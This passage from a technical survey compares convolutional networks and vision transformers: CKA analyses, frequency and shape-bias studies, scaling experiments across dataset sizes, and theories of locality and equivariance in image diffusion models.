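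$$\operatorname{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}} .$$

The score is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match and 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating or permuting a layer's units doesn't change the dot products, so it doesn't affect the score.

The CKA score mostly reflects the directions with the highest variance. Suppose one layer has a single unit with outputs $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ for four images, and a second layer has the same unit plus another with outputs $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. Their CKA is 0.71. If the additional unit's outputs are ten times smaller, the CKA is 0.99995, although only the second layer gives each image a different output.

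Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used CKA to compare the layers of ViTs and ResNets in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* Early and late layers resembled each other much more in the ViTs than in the ResNets, where they formed distinct stages. A ResNet needed about half of its layers to compute features similar to those in the lowest quarter of a ViT. When they removed the skip connection from one block of a ViT, the layers before it no longer resembled those after it, so skip connections account for much of this similarity.

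A ViT keeps the same number of tokens and features in every block, while a ResNet repeatedly lowers the resolution and adds channels. Either change could produce distinct stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using attention instead of convolution.

Raghu and colleagues also measured how far attention reaches. In large ViTs trained on about 300 million images, the early layers had both local and global heads, while the late layers had mostly global ones. Models trained only on ImageNet lacked the local heads and were less accurate. The architecture thus allows early attention to reach widely, and the training data determine how much of that reach remains.

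Schlesinger and colleagues used CKA to test for equivariance by comparing a layer's activations for the original images with those for rotated ones. If the layer is equivariant and rotating the image only permutes or rotates the layer's features, the score is exactly 1. The test doesn't require knowing in advance how the features change. They trained CNNs, ViTs and other networks with and without rotated examples. Training with rotated examples raised the last layer's score on most tasks, but not on colouring black-and-white images.

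A high CKA score doesn't prove that the features follow any particular rule, and a low one doesn't prove that information was lost. CKA also failed to detect aliasing in one experiment by Schlesinger and colleagues, where subsampling without a blur raised a direct measure of equivariance error by 62%. Similar CKA scores for a CNN and a ViT would therefore not mean that they handle small shifts equally well.

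### Which frequencies attention and convolution pass on

Park and Kim (2022) argued in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* that attention layers weaken high frequencies while convolutional layers strengthen them. A short calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose an attention head gives a fixed weight $\alpha_m$ to the token at offset $m$. Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so the head multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by a factor of size

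$$\Big|\sum_m \alpha_m e^{i\omega m}\Big| \;\le\; \sum_m \alpha_m = 1 .$$

A constant pattern keeps its full strength, and no other wave can gain strength relative to it. With equal weights on three neighbouring tokens, a pattern that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ shrinks to a third of its strength. Convolutional filters don't have this limit because their weights can be negative. For example, the filter $(-1, 2, -1)$ removes the constant pattern and multiplies the alternating one by four.

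The limit does not hold when attention depends on content. For example, if six tokens have brightness values from 1 to 6, in order, and the three darkest attend only to the first token while the three brightest attend only to the last, the output is $(1, 1, 1, 6, 6, 6)$. This turns a smooth gradient into a sharp edge. A ViT's skip connections and per-token networks also let high frequencies through.

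The evidence for convolution is mixed. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) reports that deeper layers contained more high-frequency energy in all three CNNs it compared. But Frija-Altarac and Toews found that the 3×3 filters of VGG16 and ResNet-50 consist mainly of constant patterns and gradients, the smoothest patterns available. Convolution therefore permits strong high frequencies without requiring them, and the extra energy may come from ReLUs and subsampling rather than from the filters.

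### Shape and texture at equal accuracy

Local filters might also make a network rely more on texture, which is visible in a small patch, than on shape, which often isn't. The usual test uses images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A model's shape bias is the share of its decisions that follow the shape, among those that follow either cue.

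Early comparisons favoured ViTs partly because ViTs had more modern training procedures than the ResNets they competed with. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, made a fairer comparison with ConvNeXt, a modern CNN. They compared two pairs of models, all with 87 to 89 million weights:

- The supervised ViT and ConvNeXt learned from labelled images, and both reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet.
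- The CLIP versions learned to match 400 million images with their captions. They reached 67.0% and 66.3% on ImageNet without training on its labels.

The supervised ViT had a clearly stronger shape bias than the supervised ConvNeXt. CLIP training raised the shape bias of the ViT by 7% and of the ConvNeXt by 12%, which nearly closed the gap. The CLIP ViT had the highest shape bias of the four models, but it followed the shape in only 46.4% of cases. An earlier ViT with 22 billion weights had reached 87%.

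Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that convolution's locality makes ConvNeXt more inclined to learn textures. The supervised pair is consistent with this, but the CLIP pair shows that a CNN with the same local filters can still come close to a ViT. Training therefore matters at least as much as locality here. The experiment cannot show which part of the training matters, because the CLIP models differ from the supervised ones in both objective and images. Weight sharing probably doesn't explain the gap between ConvNeXt and the ViT, since ViTs also apply the same weights to every patch.

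### The spectrum of patch features in a trained ViT

Raw image patches vary mainly in a few directions, which raises the question of whether the features a trained network computes from them do too. Wang and Ma (2026), in *A Patch is More Than a Token*, studied DINOv3, a family of ViTs trained without labels. They showed the network each patch 32 times, with small changes to the crop, scale, proportions and surroundings, and measured how that patch's features varied, rather than how features differed between patches. They used two sets of 4,096 patches.

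The variation was concentrated in very few directions, and more so in larger models. These are the results for the second set:

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each patch's features | 384 | 1,280 |
| Effective number of directions | 2.50 | 2.02 |
| Share of the strongest direction | 61.6% | 70.0% |
| Share of the four strongest directions | 88.1% | 92.6% |

The directions differed from patch to patch. Those that Wang and Ma derived from 16 of a patch's views explained 71% to 80% of the variation in the other 16, while directions from a different patch explained only 8% to 12%. Similarly, Hénaff and colleagues found that filter responses in photographs lie close to a line within each neighbourhood, but that the line changes from place to place.

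The low number of directions is not very surprising, because the views differed in only a few ways. If features change smoothly with the crop, scale, proportions and surroundings, small changes to these settings can produce only about as many directions as there are settings. The increase in concentration with model size is more informative, since all the models received the same kinds of views. But every model in the study was a ViT from one family. Researchers would need to test a CNN with the same training images and objective to find out whether the concentration depends on attention, on shared patch processing or on neither.

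## Convolutional networks and vision transformers as training sets grow

CNNs have a reputation for beating ViTs on small training sets and losing to them on large ones. This reputation combines three claims:

- Convolution helps when data are scarce.
- Its advantage fades as the training set grows.
- Convolution eventually becomes a handicap, so a ViT with the same data and computation ends up more accurate.

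The last claim needs its own evidence, because an advantage can shrink to nothing without turning into a disadvantage.

A ViT also applies the same weights to every patch, so these comparisons test locality more than weight sharing. They also test whether it helps to combine positions according to the image's content, as attention does. In many of them, the models differ in training as well as architecture.

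### The experiment behind the common view

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared ViTs with ResNets in three ways. They first pre-trained ViTs on three labelled collections of photographs, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on ImageNet at 384×384 pixels. In the model names below, B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

| Pre-training set | Images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 |
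|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% | not tested |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

When pre-trained on ImageNet alone, the ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, and the larger ViT did worse than the smaller one. With 14 million images, the two families performed about equally. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) lists accuracies of 84.4% and 85.4% for two large ResNets pre-trained on this larger set. With JFT-300M, the best ResNet reached 87.5%, below the largest ViT.

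The three collections differ in their labels and contents as well as their size, so for a cleaner test Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on random subsets of JFT with 9, 30 and 90 million images, using the same settings for every subset. They fitted a linear classifier to the frozen features, using a few labelled ImageNet images per class. ViT-B/32, which runs slightly faster than ResNet-50, did much worse than ResNet-50 with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. ViT-L/16 also overtook a wide 152-layer ResNet in this range. The networks had no extra regularization on the smaller subsets. Because the ViTs overfitted more than the ResNets, this probably increased the number of images the ViTs needed to overtake them.

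The third comparison used all of JFT and measured the computation spent on pre-training. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, followed in brackets by the computation in exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). The hybrids apply a ResNet and pass its features to a ViT.

| Budget | ResNet | ViT | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 77.5% (50) | 80.7% (55) | 84.9% (106) |
| Medium | 82.1% (199) | 84.4% (196) | 85.7% (246) |
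| Large | 87.2% (3,306) | 87.1% (1,567) | 87.1% (1,668) |

ViTs needed a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same accuracy, averaged over five datasets. Hybrids were more accurate than ViTs at small computational budgets, but this advantage disappeared in larger models. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because one might expect local processing to help a ViT of any size.

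Another of their experiments suggests that a ViT has little spatial structure to learn. Removing the position embeddings from a ViT-B/16 left it with no information about which patches were neighbours, but lowered its accuracy with a linear classifier only from 64.2% to 61.4%. Much of the useful local structure lies within the 16×16 patches, and the division into patches is built into the architecture.

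These experiments support all three claims for the ResNets and training methods of 2020. Later work changed both.

### Better training recipes

DeiT, which appeared soon after the original ViT, showed that much of ViT's low accuracy on ImageNet came from how it was trained. DeiT-B has nearly the same architecture as ViT-B/16. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, DeiT-B reached 83.1% accuracy at 384×384 pixels, compared with 77.9% for ViT-B/16. Both trained for 300 epochs, so longer training does not explain the gain. Pre-training ViT-B/16 on 14 million images had raised its accuracy to 84.0%, so the new training recipe gave most of the improvement that came from using ten times as many images.

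The recipe used heavy augmentation and regularization. Besides CutMix, it included Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training.

Another version of DeiT also learned from a CNN. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), this version had an extra token for knowledge transfer, and its default teacher was RegNetY-16GF, a CNN with 84 million weights. A ViT can therefore acquire some of a CNN's inductive bias through its training targets, without changes to its attention layers. The 83.1% above is for the version without a teacher.

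CNNs also benefited from modern training methods. When Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with a recipe close to DeiT's, for 300 epochs instead of 90, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. A comparison between a new ViT and an old ResNet result therefore partly measures improvements in training.

### ConvNeXt and the Swin transformer

Liu and colleagues then built ConvNeXt by changing the design of ResNet-50 step by step, borrowing choices from transformers but adding no attention. They kept the training recipe fixed and the computation roughly constant.

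| Change | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with the modern recipe | 78.8% |
| Different number of blocks per stage | 79.4% |
| First layer cuts the image into 4×4 patches | 79.5% |
| Each spatial filter sees one channel; more channels | 80.5% |
| Blocks widen in the middle instead of narrowing | 80.6% |
| Spatial filter moves to the start of the block | 79.9% |
| Filters grow from 3×3 to 7×7 | 80.6% |
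| Fewer nonlinear functions, fewer and different normalization layers | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for reducing the resolution | 82.0% |

Only the change in filter size relaxed locality, and every version kept weight sharing. Most of the ResNet's shortfall was therefore not due to either constraint.

The smallest Swin transformer, which needs the same computation as the finished ConvNeXt, reached 81.3% accuracy. Swin also has locality because it restricts attention to small windows, so the comparison is mainly between fixed filters and weights that depend on the image content. The two models used nearly the same training images, resolution and number of parameters. When trained only on ImageNet at 224×224 pixels, ConvNeXt led by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points at three model sizes. After pre-training on 14 million images, it led by 0.6 points at the third of these sizes and by 0.3 points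 at a larger one, so more data did not shift the advantage toward attention.

A less well-known experiment in the same paper is more informative about locality. Liu and colleagues built versions of ConvNeXt that keep a 14×14 grid of positions throughout, like a ViT, and compared them with ViTs whose attention covers the whole image. The networks were again closely matched in computation, number of weights and resolution, and all were trained on ImageNet alone.

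| Size | ViT | ConvNeXt on a fixed grid |
|---|---|---|
| 22 million weights | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| 87 million weights | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| About 305 million weights | 82.6% | 82.6% |

Locality made almost no difference in this comparison, even though it used ImageNet, the dataset on which the ViTs of 2020 fell behind convolutional networks. The ViT results come from other papers with their own modern training recipes, so the training was similar but not identical. The locality constraint was also fairly weak, because a 7×7 filter covers a quarter of a 14×14 grid.

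### Replacing convolution with attention, stage by stage

The best evidence that convolution can become a disadvantage comes from *CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which compares five networks of similar size that use a similar amount of computation. Four of them reduce the resolution in stages, beginning with convolution and using attention in the last zero, one, two or three stages. The fifth, like a ViT, cuts the image into large patches at once and uses only attention. Each network was trained separately on ImageNet for 300 epochs and on JFT, which has more than 300 million images, for three epochs, without augmentation or regularization.

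On ImageNet, the gap between training and test performance tended to widen as attention replaced convolution, and the ViT-like network's gap was by far the largest. The ranking on JFT was largely the reverse:

1. The networks with two and three attention stages did best and were about equal.
2. The ViT-like network came next, after a slow start.
3. The network with one attention stage followed.
4. The purely convolutional network came last.

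The attention in these networks uses a modified softmax. Leaving out the query and key matrices, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(x_i^T x_j + w_{i-j}\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(x_i^T x_k + w_{i-k}\big)} .$$

The trained number $w_{i-j}$ depends only on the offset between the two positions, as in a convolution. The formula does not use absolute position, so these attention layers share weights across positions as fully as convolutional layers do. Weight sharing therefore cannot explain the reversal on JFT, which must come from locality or fixed filters.

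Dai and colleagues also removed the offset term, which lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points when training on ImageNet alone and by 0.5 points after pre-training on ImageNet-21k. The benefit did not appear to shrink with ten times as many images, although the two tests seem to have used networks of different sizes.

Convolution in the early layers did not hurt performance either. Using three attention stages instead of two brought no improvement on JFT, and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, the network with two attention stages was better, at 82.4% compared with 81.8%. Dai and colleagues therefore chose two convolutional stages followed by two attention stages for their final design, CoAtNet.

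### Modern CNNs on hundreds of millions of images

The purely convolutional network in that comparison trained for only three epochs and used 3×3 filters. Stronger CNNs did much better on the same dataset. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after pre-training on JFT-300M, with computation measured in days on one core of a TPU-v3, a Google chip for neural networks.

| Network | Type | Core-days | ImageNet accuracy |
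|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-L | ResNet | 9,900 | 87.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | ViT | 2,500 | 88.6% |
| NFNet-F4+ | CNN | 1,860 | 89.2% |
| CoAtNet-5 | convolution, then attention | 1,820 | 89.8% |

NFNets are CNNs that train without the usual normalization layers. NFNet-F4+ was more accurate than ViT-H/14 after less computation, so the ViT's lead over ResNets in 2020 did not extend to CNNs in general. The test images for the last three networks were all 512 or 518 pixels wide, but the training recipes differed.

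Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, extended the test to JFT-4B, a dataset of about 4 billion labelled images. They trained NFNets of many sizes, using from 400 to 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours. On logarithmic axes, the loss on new images fell along a straight line as computation increased. The table compares the best network, which trained for eight epochs, with published ViT results.

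| Network | Pre-training images | Core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 4 billion | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 3 billion | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 3 billion | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | 3 billion | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Changing the augmentation during fine-tuning raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that pre-trained ViTs outperform pre-trained CNNs when compared fairly.

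Their own comparison matches the models only on computation, and only approximately. They did not train any ViTs, and they estimated the ViTs' core-hours from the models' speed on TPU-v4 chips, for which NFNets had been optimized. The NFNets were also trained on a larger image collection with a different recipe. The result is good evidence against a large handicap for CNNs, but it does not rule out a small one.

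Smith and colleagues' result does not directly contradict the ranking that Dai and colleagues found on JFT, because Dai and colleagues measured performance on the pre-training task. Smith and colleagues found that the networks with the lowest pre-training loss were not always the most accurate after fine-tuning.

Combining convolutional and attention layers still helped at this scale. When trained on 3 billion images, CoAtNet-6 matched ViT-G/14's accuracy with less than a quarter of the computation, and CoAtNet-7 reached 90.9%. Hybrids therefore do not always lose their lead over pure transformers, although they did in 2020.

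All these experiments concern photographs. In the synthetic hierarchies described earlier, a CNN's lead over a transformer even grew with the amount of data.

### Small scientific datasets

Many scientific datasets contain only thousands of images. In *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025), Vargdal, Reis and colleagues trained networks to predict how easily a fluid flows through a porous material in each direction. The inputs were artificial black-and-white images of 128×128 pixels, and the labels came from fluid simulations. The table shows the share of the variation in the labels that each network did not explain after training on 16,000 images.

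| Augmentation | ConvNeXt-Small | ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91% | 6.01% |
| One random reflection (left–right) | 0.51% | 4.50% |
| Random rotation by 90°, 180° or 270° | 0.25% | 3.29% |
| All eight rotations and reflections | 0.10% | 0.14% |

The ViT's error was 6.6 times ConvNeXt's without augmentation and 1.4 times ConvNeXt's with all eight versions of each image. Neither architecture has rotation or reflection symmetry built in, so the lack of these symmetries doesn't fully explain why the ViT needs augmentation more. Augmentation also gives the ViT more varied examples from which to learn everything besides these symmetries.

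The number of original images had a similar effect. ConvNeXt's accuracy had almost levelled off after 10,000 to 13,000 training images, while the ViT came close to it only with all 16,000. The ViT also needed about 1,000 epochs to reach its best result, compared with 400 for ConvNeXt-Small.

Vargdal and colleagues used the same optimizer, learning rate and other main settings for both architectures. They did not match computation, since an image of this size gives the ViT only 64 tokens and therefore less computation per image. They tried 8×8 patches to increase the number of tokens, but the ViTs then failed to learn at all, although smaller patches helped DeiT-B on ImageNet. They attribute the failure to small black-and-white patches containing too little information, but it could also come from training settings that did not suit the longer sequences.

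*A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) found a similar dependence on data when fine-tuning pre-trained networks to estimate the geometric relation between two views of a street scene. With plenty of fine-tuning data, ViTs did better than CNNs of similar size with the same training objective. With little data, CNNs did about as well as ViTs with 16×16 patches, and a CLIP-trained ResNet did best with the smallest training set. CNNs had no clear general advantage on small datasets, perhaps because all the networks had already learned from large image collections.

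### Convergence in predicting the visual cortex

Few studies vary training set size over a wide range for many architectures. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) did so with more than 600 networks in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, but they measured how well each network matched the visual cortex, not how accurately it classified images.

The networks processed images that monkeys or people had seen during brain recordings. For each brain region, a linear formula was fitted to predict the recorded responses from one layer's features. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new images, adjusted for noise in the recordings. Every network went through the same procedure on eight datasets, which ranged from single-electrode recordings to brain scans.

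Architecture mattered most when the networks had trained on few images. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with feedback loops modelled on the brain, scored well after very little pre-training, while ViTs scored lower. The differences shrank with more data and computation, and some ViTs eventually overtook CORnet-S.

This fits the claims that convolution helps with little data and that its advantage fades. However, Gokce and colleagues also found that the score levels off. They describe it by

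$$S = E - A\,(X + 10^{\lambda})^{-\alpha},$$

where $X$ is the number of training images, the number of weights or the amount of computation, and the other letters are fitted constants. As $X$ grows, the score approaches the ceiling $E$. If different architectures approach similar ceilings, their scores have to converge, even if their accuracy in recognizing objects continues to differ.

### The same pre-training for both architectures

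Another way to isolate the effect of architecture is to give a CNN and a ViT the same pre-training and then test both on a new task. Shkolnikov (2026) compared ConvNeXt-L with DeiT3-L, a ViT, after both had been pre-trained using only ImageNet's labels. A linear model then used each network's frozen features to predict how much each finger was bent in photographs of hands. ConvNeXt's features explained 40.5% of the variation and the ViT's explained 37.9%, although the ViT had about 50% more weights.

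Pre-training ConvNeXt on about ten times as many images raised its score to 45.5%, a larger change than switching architectures produced. Several ViTs pre-trained without class labels or on images with captions reached about 55%. Comparing ConvNeXt only with these ViTs would have given the false impression that attention caused the whole difference.

The DINOv3 family allows a similar comparison at a much larger scale. Its largest member is a ViT with 6.7 billion weights, pre-trained without labels on 1.689 billion images, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). In *DINOv3* (2025), this model was the teacher for smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts. The table shows some of these students, with computation in billions of operations per 512×512 image. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, ObjectNet contains everyday objects in unusual positions, and ADE20k tests segmentation,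 which assigns a class to every pixel.

| Student | Weights | Computation | ImageNet, corrected labels | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S+ | 29 million | 79 | 88.0 | 68.8 | 54.6 | 48.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 81 | 89.2 | 78.2 | 61.3 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 152 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 65.2 | 47.8 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 216 | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 | 51.8 |

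With equal computation, ConvNeXt-B did better than ViT-S+ on all three classification tests and worse on segmentation. With an equal number of weights, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B were close on classification, but ViT-B was 5.5 points better on segmentation and used 2.7 times the computation. Which architecture is better therefore depends on the task and on whether the comparison equalizes computation or the number of weights.

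The segmentation result may not be a direct effect of locality. ConvNeXt's last stage has only a quarter as many positions as a ViT with 16×16 patches, so it keeps less spatial detail. The teacher was a ViT, so its features may be easier for another ViT to imitate. Pre-training again mattered more than architecture, since ConvNeXt-B scored only 26.5 on ADE20k after ordinary training with class labels.

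Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge*, tested DINOv3 students on photographs from outdoor robots, using the same segmentation method and nearly the same training recipe. The ViT-H+ scored 74.7% and the ConvNeXt-L 70.4%, but this difference does not isolate the effect of convolution, because the ViT had four times as many weights and the ConvNeXt had not finished training. A Swin transformer with 3 billion weights and ordinary supervised pre-training reached only 66.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that pre-training explains the ranking better than size does.

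In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a CNN and a ViT on the same 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans by having them reconstruct hidden parts of each scan. The CNN did better at segmentation, across 34 datasets, and at detecting abnormalities. The ViT did better at classifying whole scans, finding similar ones and writing reports. The two architectures had equal computing budgets in the preliminary experiments but not in the final training runs.

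Harsy and colleagues attribute the pattern to convolution's spatial precision and attention's ability to relate distant parts of a scan. For classification, though, the pre-training task explains at least part of the pattern, because it substantially improved the ViT but made the CNN perform worse than when it was trained from scratch. A different pre-training task might have narrowed the gap without changing the CNN's local filters.

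## Locality and equivariance in image diffusion models

The task an image diffusion model learns has a known best solution. Researchers can therefore calculate how locality or weight sharing would change that solution, and check which version matches the images a trained network produces.

These comparisons use diffusion models, which make images by removing noise. Training adds Gaussian noise $z$ to an image $x$ to give $y = x + \sigma z$, and the network learns to predict $x$ from $y$ by minimizing the squared error. The noise level $\sigma$ ranges from almost zero to values so high that the image disappears. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts a clean image and moves the noisy image slightly toward that prediction. It repeats this at lower and lower noise levels until no noise is left.

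### Why the best denoiser only copies

For a finite training set $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each one is to have produced $y$:

$$\hat x(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_k \exp\!\big(-\|y-x_k\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)} .$$

Suppose there are two training images, and the squared distance from $y$ to one is 2 less than the squared distance to the other. The nearer image has 56% of the weight at $\sigma = 2$ and 98% at $\sigma = 0.5$. Each step toward the nearer image also raises its weight, so the process ends at a copy of a training image.

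A network that solved its training task perfectly could therefore produce only copies. Real diffusion models produce new images, so they must miss the optimum in some systematic way. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) worked out what happens if locality and weight sharing cause this deviation.

### The best local and equivariant denoiser

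Suppose the prediction for pixel $q$ can depend only on the patch $p_q(y)$ around it. The best prediction is still a weighted average over the training images, but the weights are now computed by comparing patches instead of whole images. Each pixel has its own weights, so distant pixels can converge to values from different training images.

Weight sharing adds the requirement that the same function $f$ of the patch applies at every position. Minimizing the squared error summed over positions makes $f(p)$ the average of all central pixels whose patches could have produced $p$, wherever they occur. The sum then runs over the whole patch multiset:

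$$\hat x_q(y) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\; x_{i,j}, \qquad w_{ij} \propto \exp\!\big(-\|p_q(y) - p_j(x_i)\|^2/2\sigma^2\big),$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is pixel $j$ of training image $i$ and the weights add up to 1. For CIFAR-10 with wrap-around borders, each pixel chooses among 51.2 million patches, compared with 50,000 under locality alone.

| Constraint on the denoiser | Images it can generate |
|---|---|
| None | training images |
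| Weight sharing | shifted training images |
| Locality | mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Both | mosaics of training patches from any position |

In this theory, locality makes new combinations possible, and weight sharing enlarges the supply of patches.

Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel of the result equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches the patch around it. Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. On the six-pixel ring, with patches three pixels wide, each pixel must have the majority colour of its patch, so no pixel can differ from both neighbours. Of the 64 black-and-white patterns, 20 meet this condition, and 18 of those are not training images. On a ring of 32 pixels, about 4.9 million patterns meet it.

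### Predicting individual images

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. They used an eight-layer ResNet, in which each output pixel depends on at most 17×17 input pixels, and a U-Net, a CNN that lowers the resolution and then raises it again, so that each output pixel can depend on the whole 32×32 image. At each noise level, they chose the patch size in the formula that best matched the trained network, rather than predicting it from the theory. The chosen size shrank to 3×3 by the end of the process.

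The table shows the median $r^2$ over 100 images, where 1 is a perfect match. Except in the row with wrap-around borders, the last column accounts for zero padding, so patches at the edge match only training patches at the same distance from the border.

| Network | Training images | No constraint | Locality | Locality and weight sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
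| ResNet | CelebA faces | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet | MNIST digits | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, wrap-around borders | MNIST digits | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| U-Net | CelebA faces | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| U-Net with attention | CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Locality accounts for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10. Weight sharing matters most for digit images with wrap-around borders, where the network has no edge it can use to work out positions.

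The U-Net trained on faces is an exception, because the version without weight sharing predicts its outputs better. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same places in every CelebA image, and this U-Net can use the image borders to locate each pixel. The ResNet's receptive field is too small for that, and its faces were less structured.

The formula also reproduced typical errors of diffusion models, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

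For the U-Net with attention, the match on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.77. The U-Net often produced a recognizable object where the formula gave a less coherent mosaic with a similar layout. Kamb and Ganguli reused the patch sizes from the ResNet, so fitting them to the U-Net might have improved the match.

The match is better early in training. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, compared local denoisers with attention-equipped U-Nets and diffusion transformers (DiTs), transformers trained to remove noise. The median $r^2$ peaked at about 0.85 to 0.93 after 10 to 30 epochs and then slowly declined. At this early stage, networks trained on separate halves of a dataset also produced nearly identical images from the same noise.

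Such agreement is a common test of generalization, but models can pass it without having learned important structure in the data. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) analyzes linear models of data that vary more in one direction than in all others. If the variance in that direction is 50% higher, the models cannot find the direction until there are more than four training examples per dimension. By then, two independently trained models already produce images with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

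### Locality from pixel correlations

Kamb and Ganguli's theory assumes that locality comes from the network. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that it comes from the images. Their starting point is the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser, which may use every pixel and has no shared weights. For centred images with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

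$$W = \Sigma\,(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} .$$

The filter multiplies each principal component with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$, so it keeps the components whose variance is large compared with the noise variance $\sigma^2$. Row $q$ of $W$ gives the weight of each input pixel in the prediction for pixel $q$.

A long row of pixels with the earlier toy correlation of 0.95 per step shows how locality arises. With variance 1 per pixel, the contribution of a neighbour falls by a constant factor for each step away from $q$:

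| Noise level $\sigma$ | Factor per pixel | Distance at which the contribution halves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 11.5 pixels |
| 1 | 0.72 | 2.1 pixels |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.3 pixels |

Averaging over many pixels helps when the noise is heavy, but a pixel's own value is almost correct when there is little noise. The filter therefore becomes more local as the noise falls, much as the patch sizes that Kamb and Ganguli had to fit become smaller. Its weights are also the same at every position, apart from the shift, because the statistics don't change with position. In this example, the data alone produce both locality and equivariance.

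Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly each output pixel of a trained network depends on each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a DiT had similar, roughly round regions of influence that resembled those of the Wiener filter, even though the DiT uses global attention. On a dataset of centred faces, a U-Net's regions had complicated shapes that varied with the output pixel's position.

### A test with an artificial pattern

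Both explanations predict local behaviour on ordinary photographs, so Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour. All the pixels of the W then varied together, however far apart they were. A U-Net trained on these images developed a W-shaped region of influence at noise levels low enough for the pattern to stand out. If convolution alone determined which pixels influence one another, the regions should have stayed compact.

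The network design was the same with and without the W, so the data caused the change, and convolution does not force a U-Net to be local. Architecture can still matter, because a U-Net's connections can span the whole image, while the small ResNet could not have linked pixels at opposite ends of a wide W in a single denoising step.

Lukoianov and colleagues then replaced the fitted square patches with regions calculated from the Wiener filter. For each output pixel, they kept the inputs whose weight was at least 2% of the largest weight in that pixel's row of the filter, and used these inputs to compare the noisy image with the training images. They also tested the patch-based denoiser from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024), which is local but not equivariant. The table shows the mean $r^2$ between each method's images and those of a trained U-Net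 without attention.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Centred faces | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best denoiser without constraints | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's local, equivariant denoiser | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Patches without equivariance | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Regions from the Wiener filter | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
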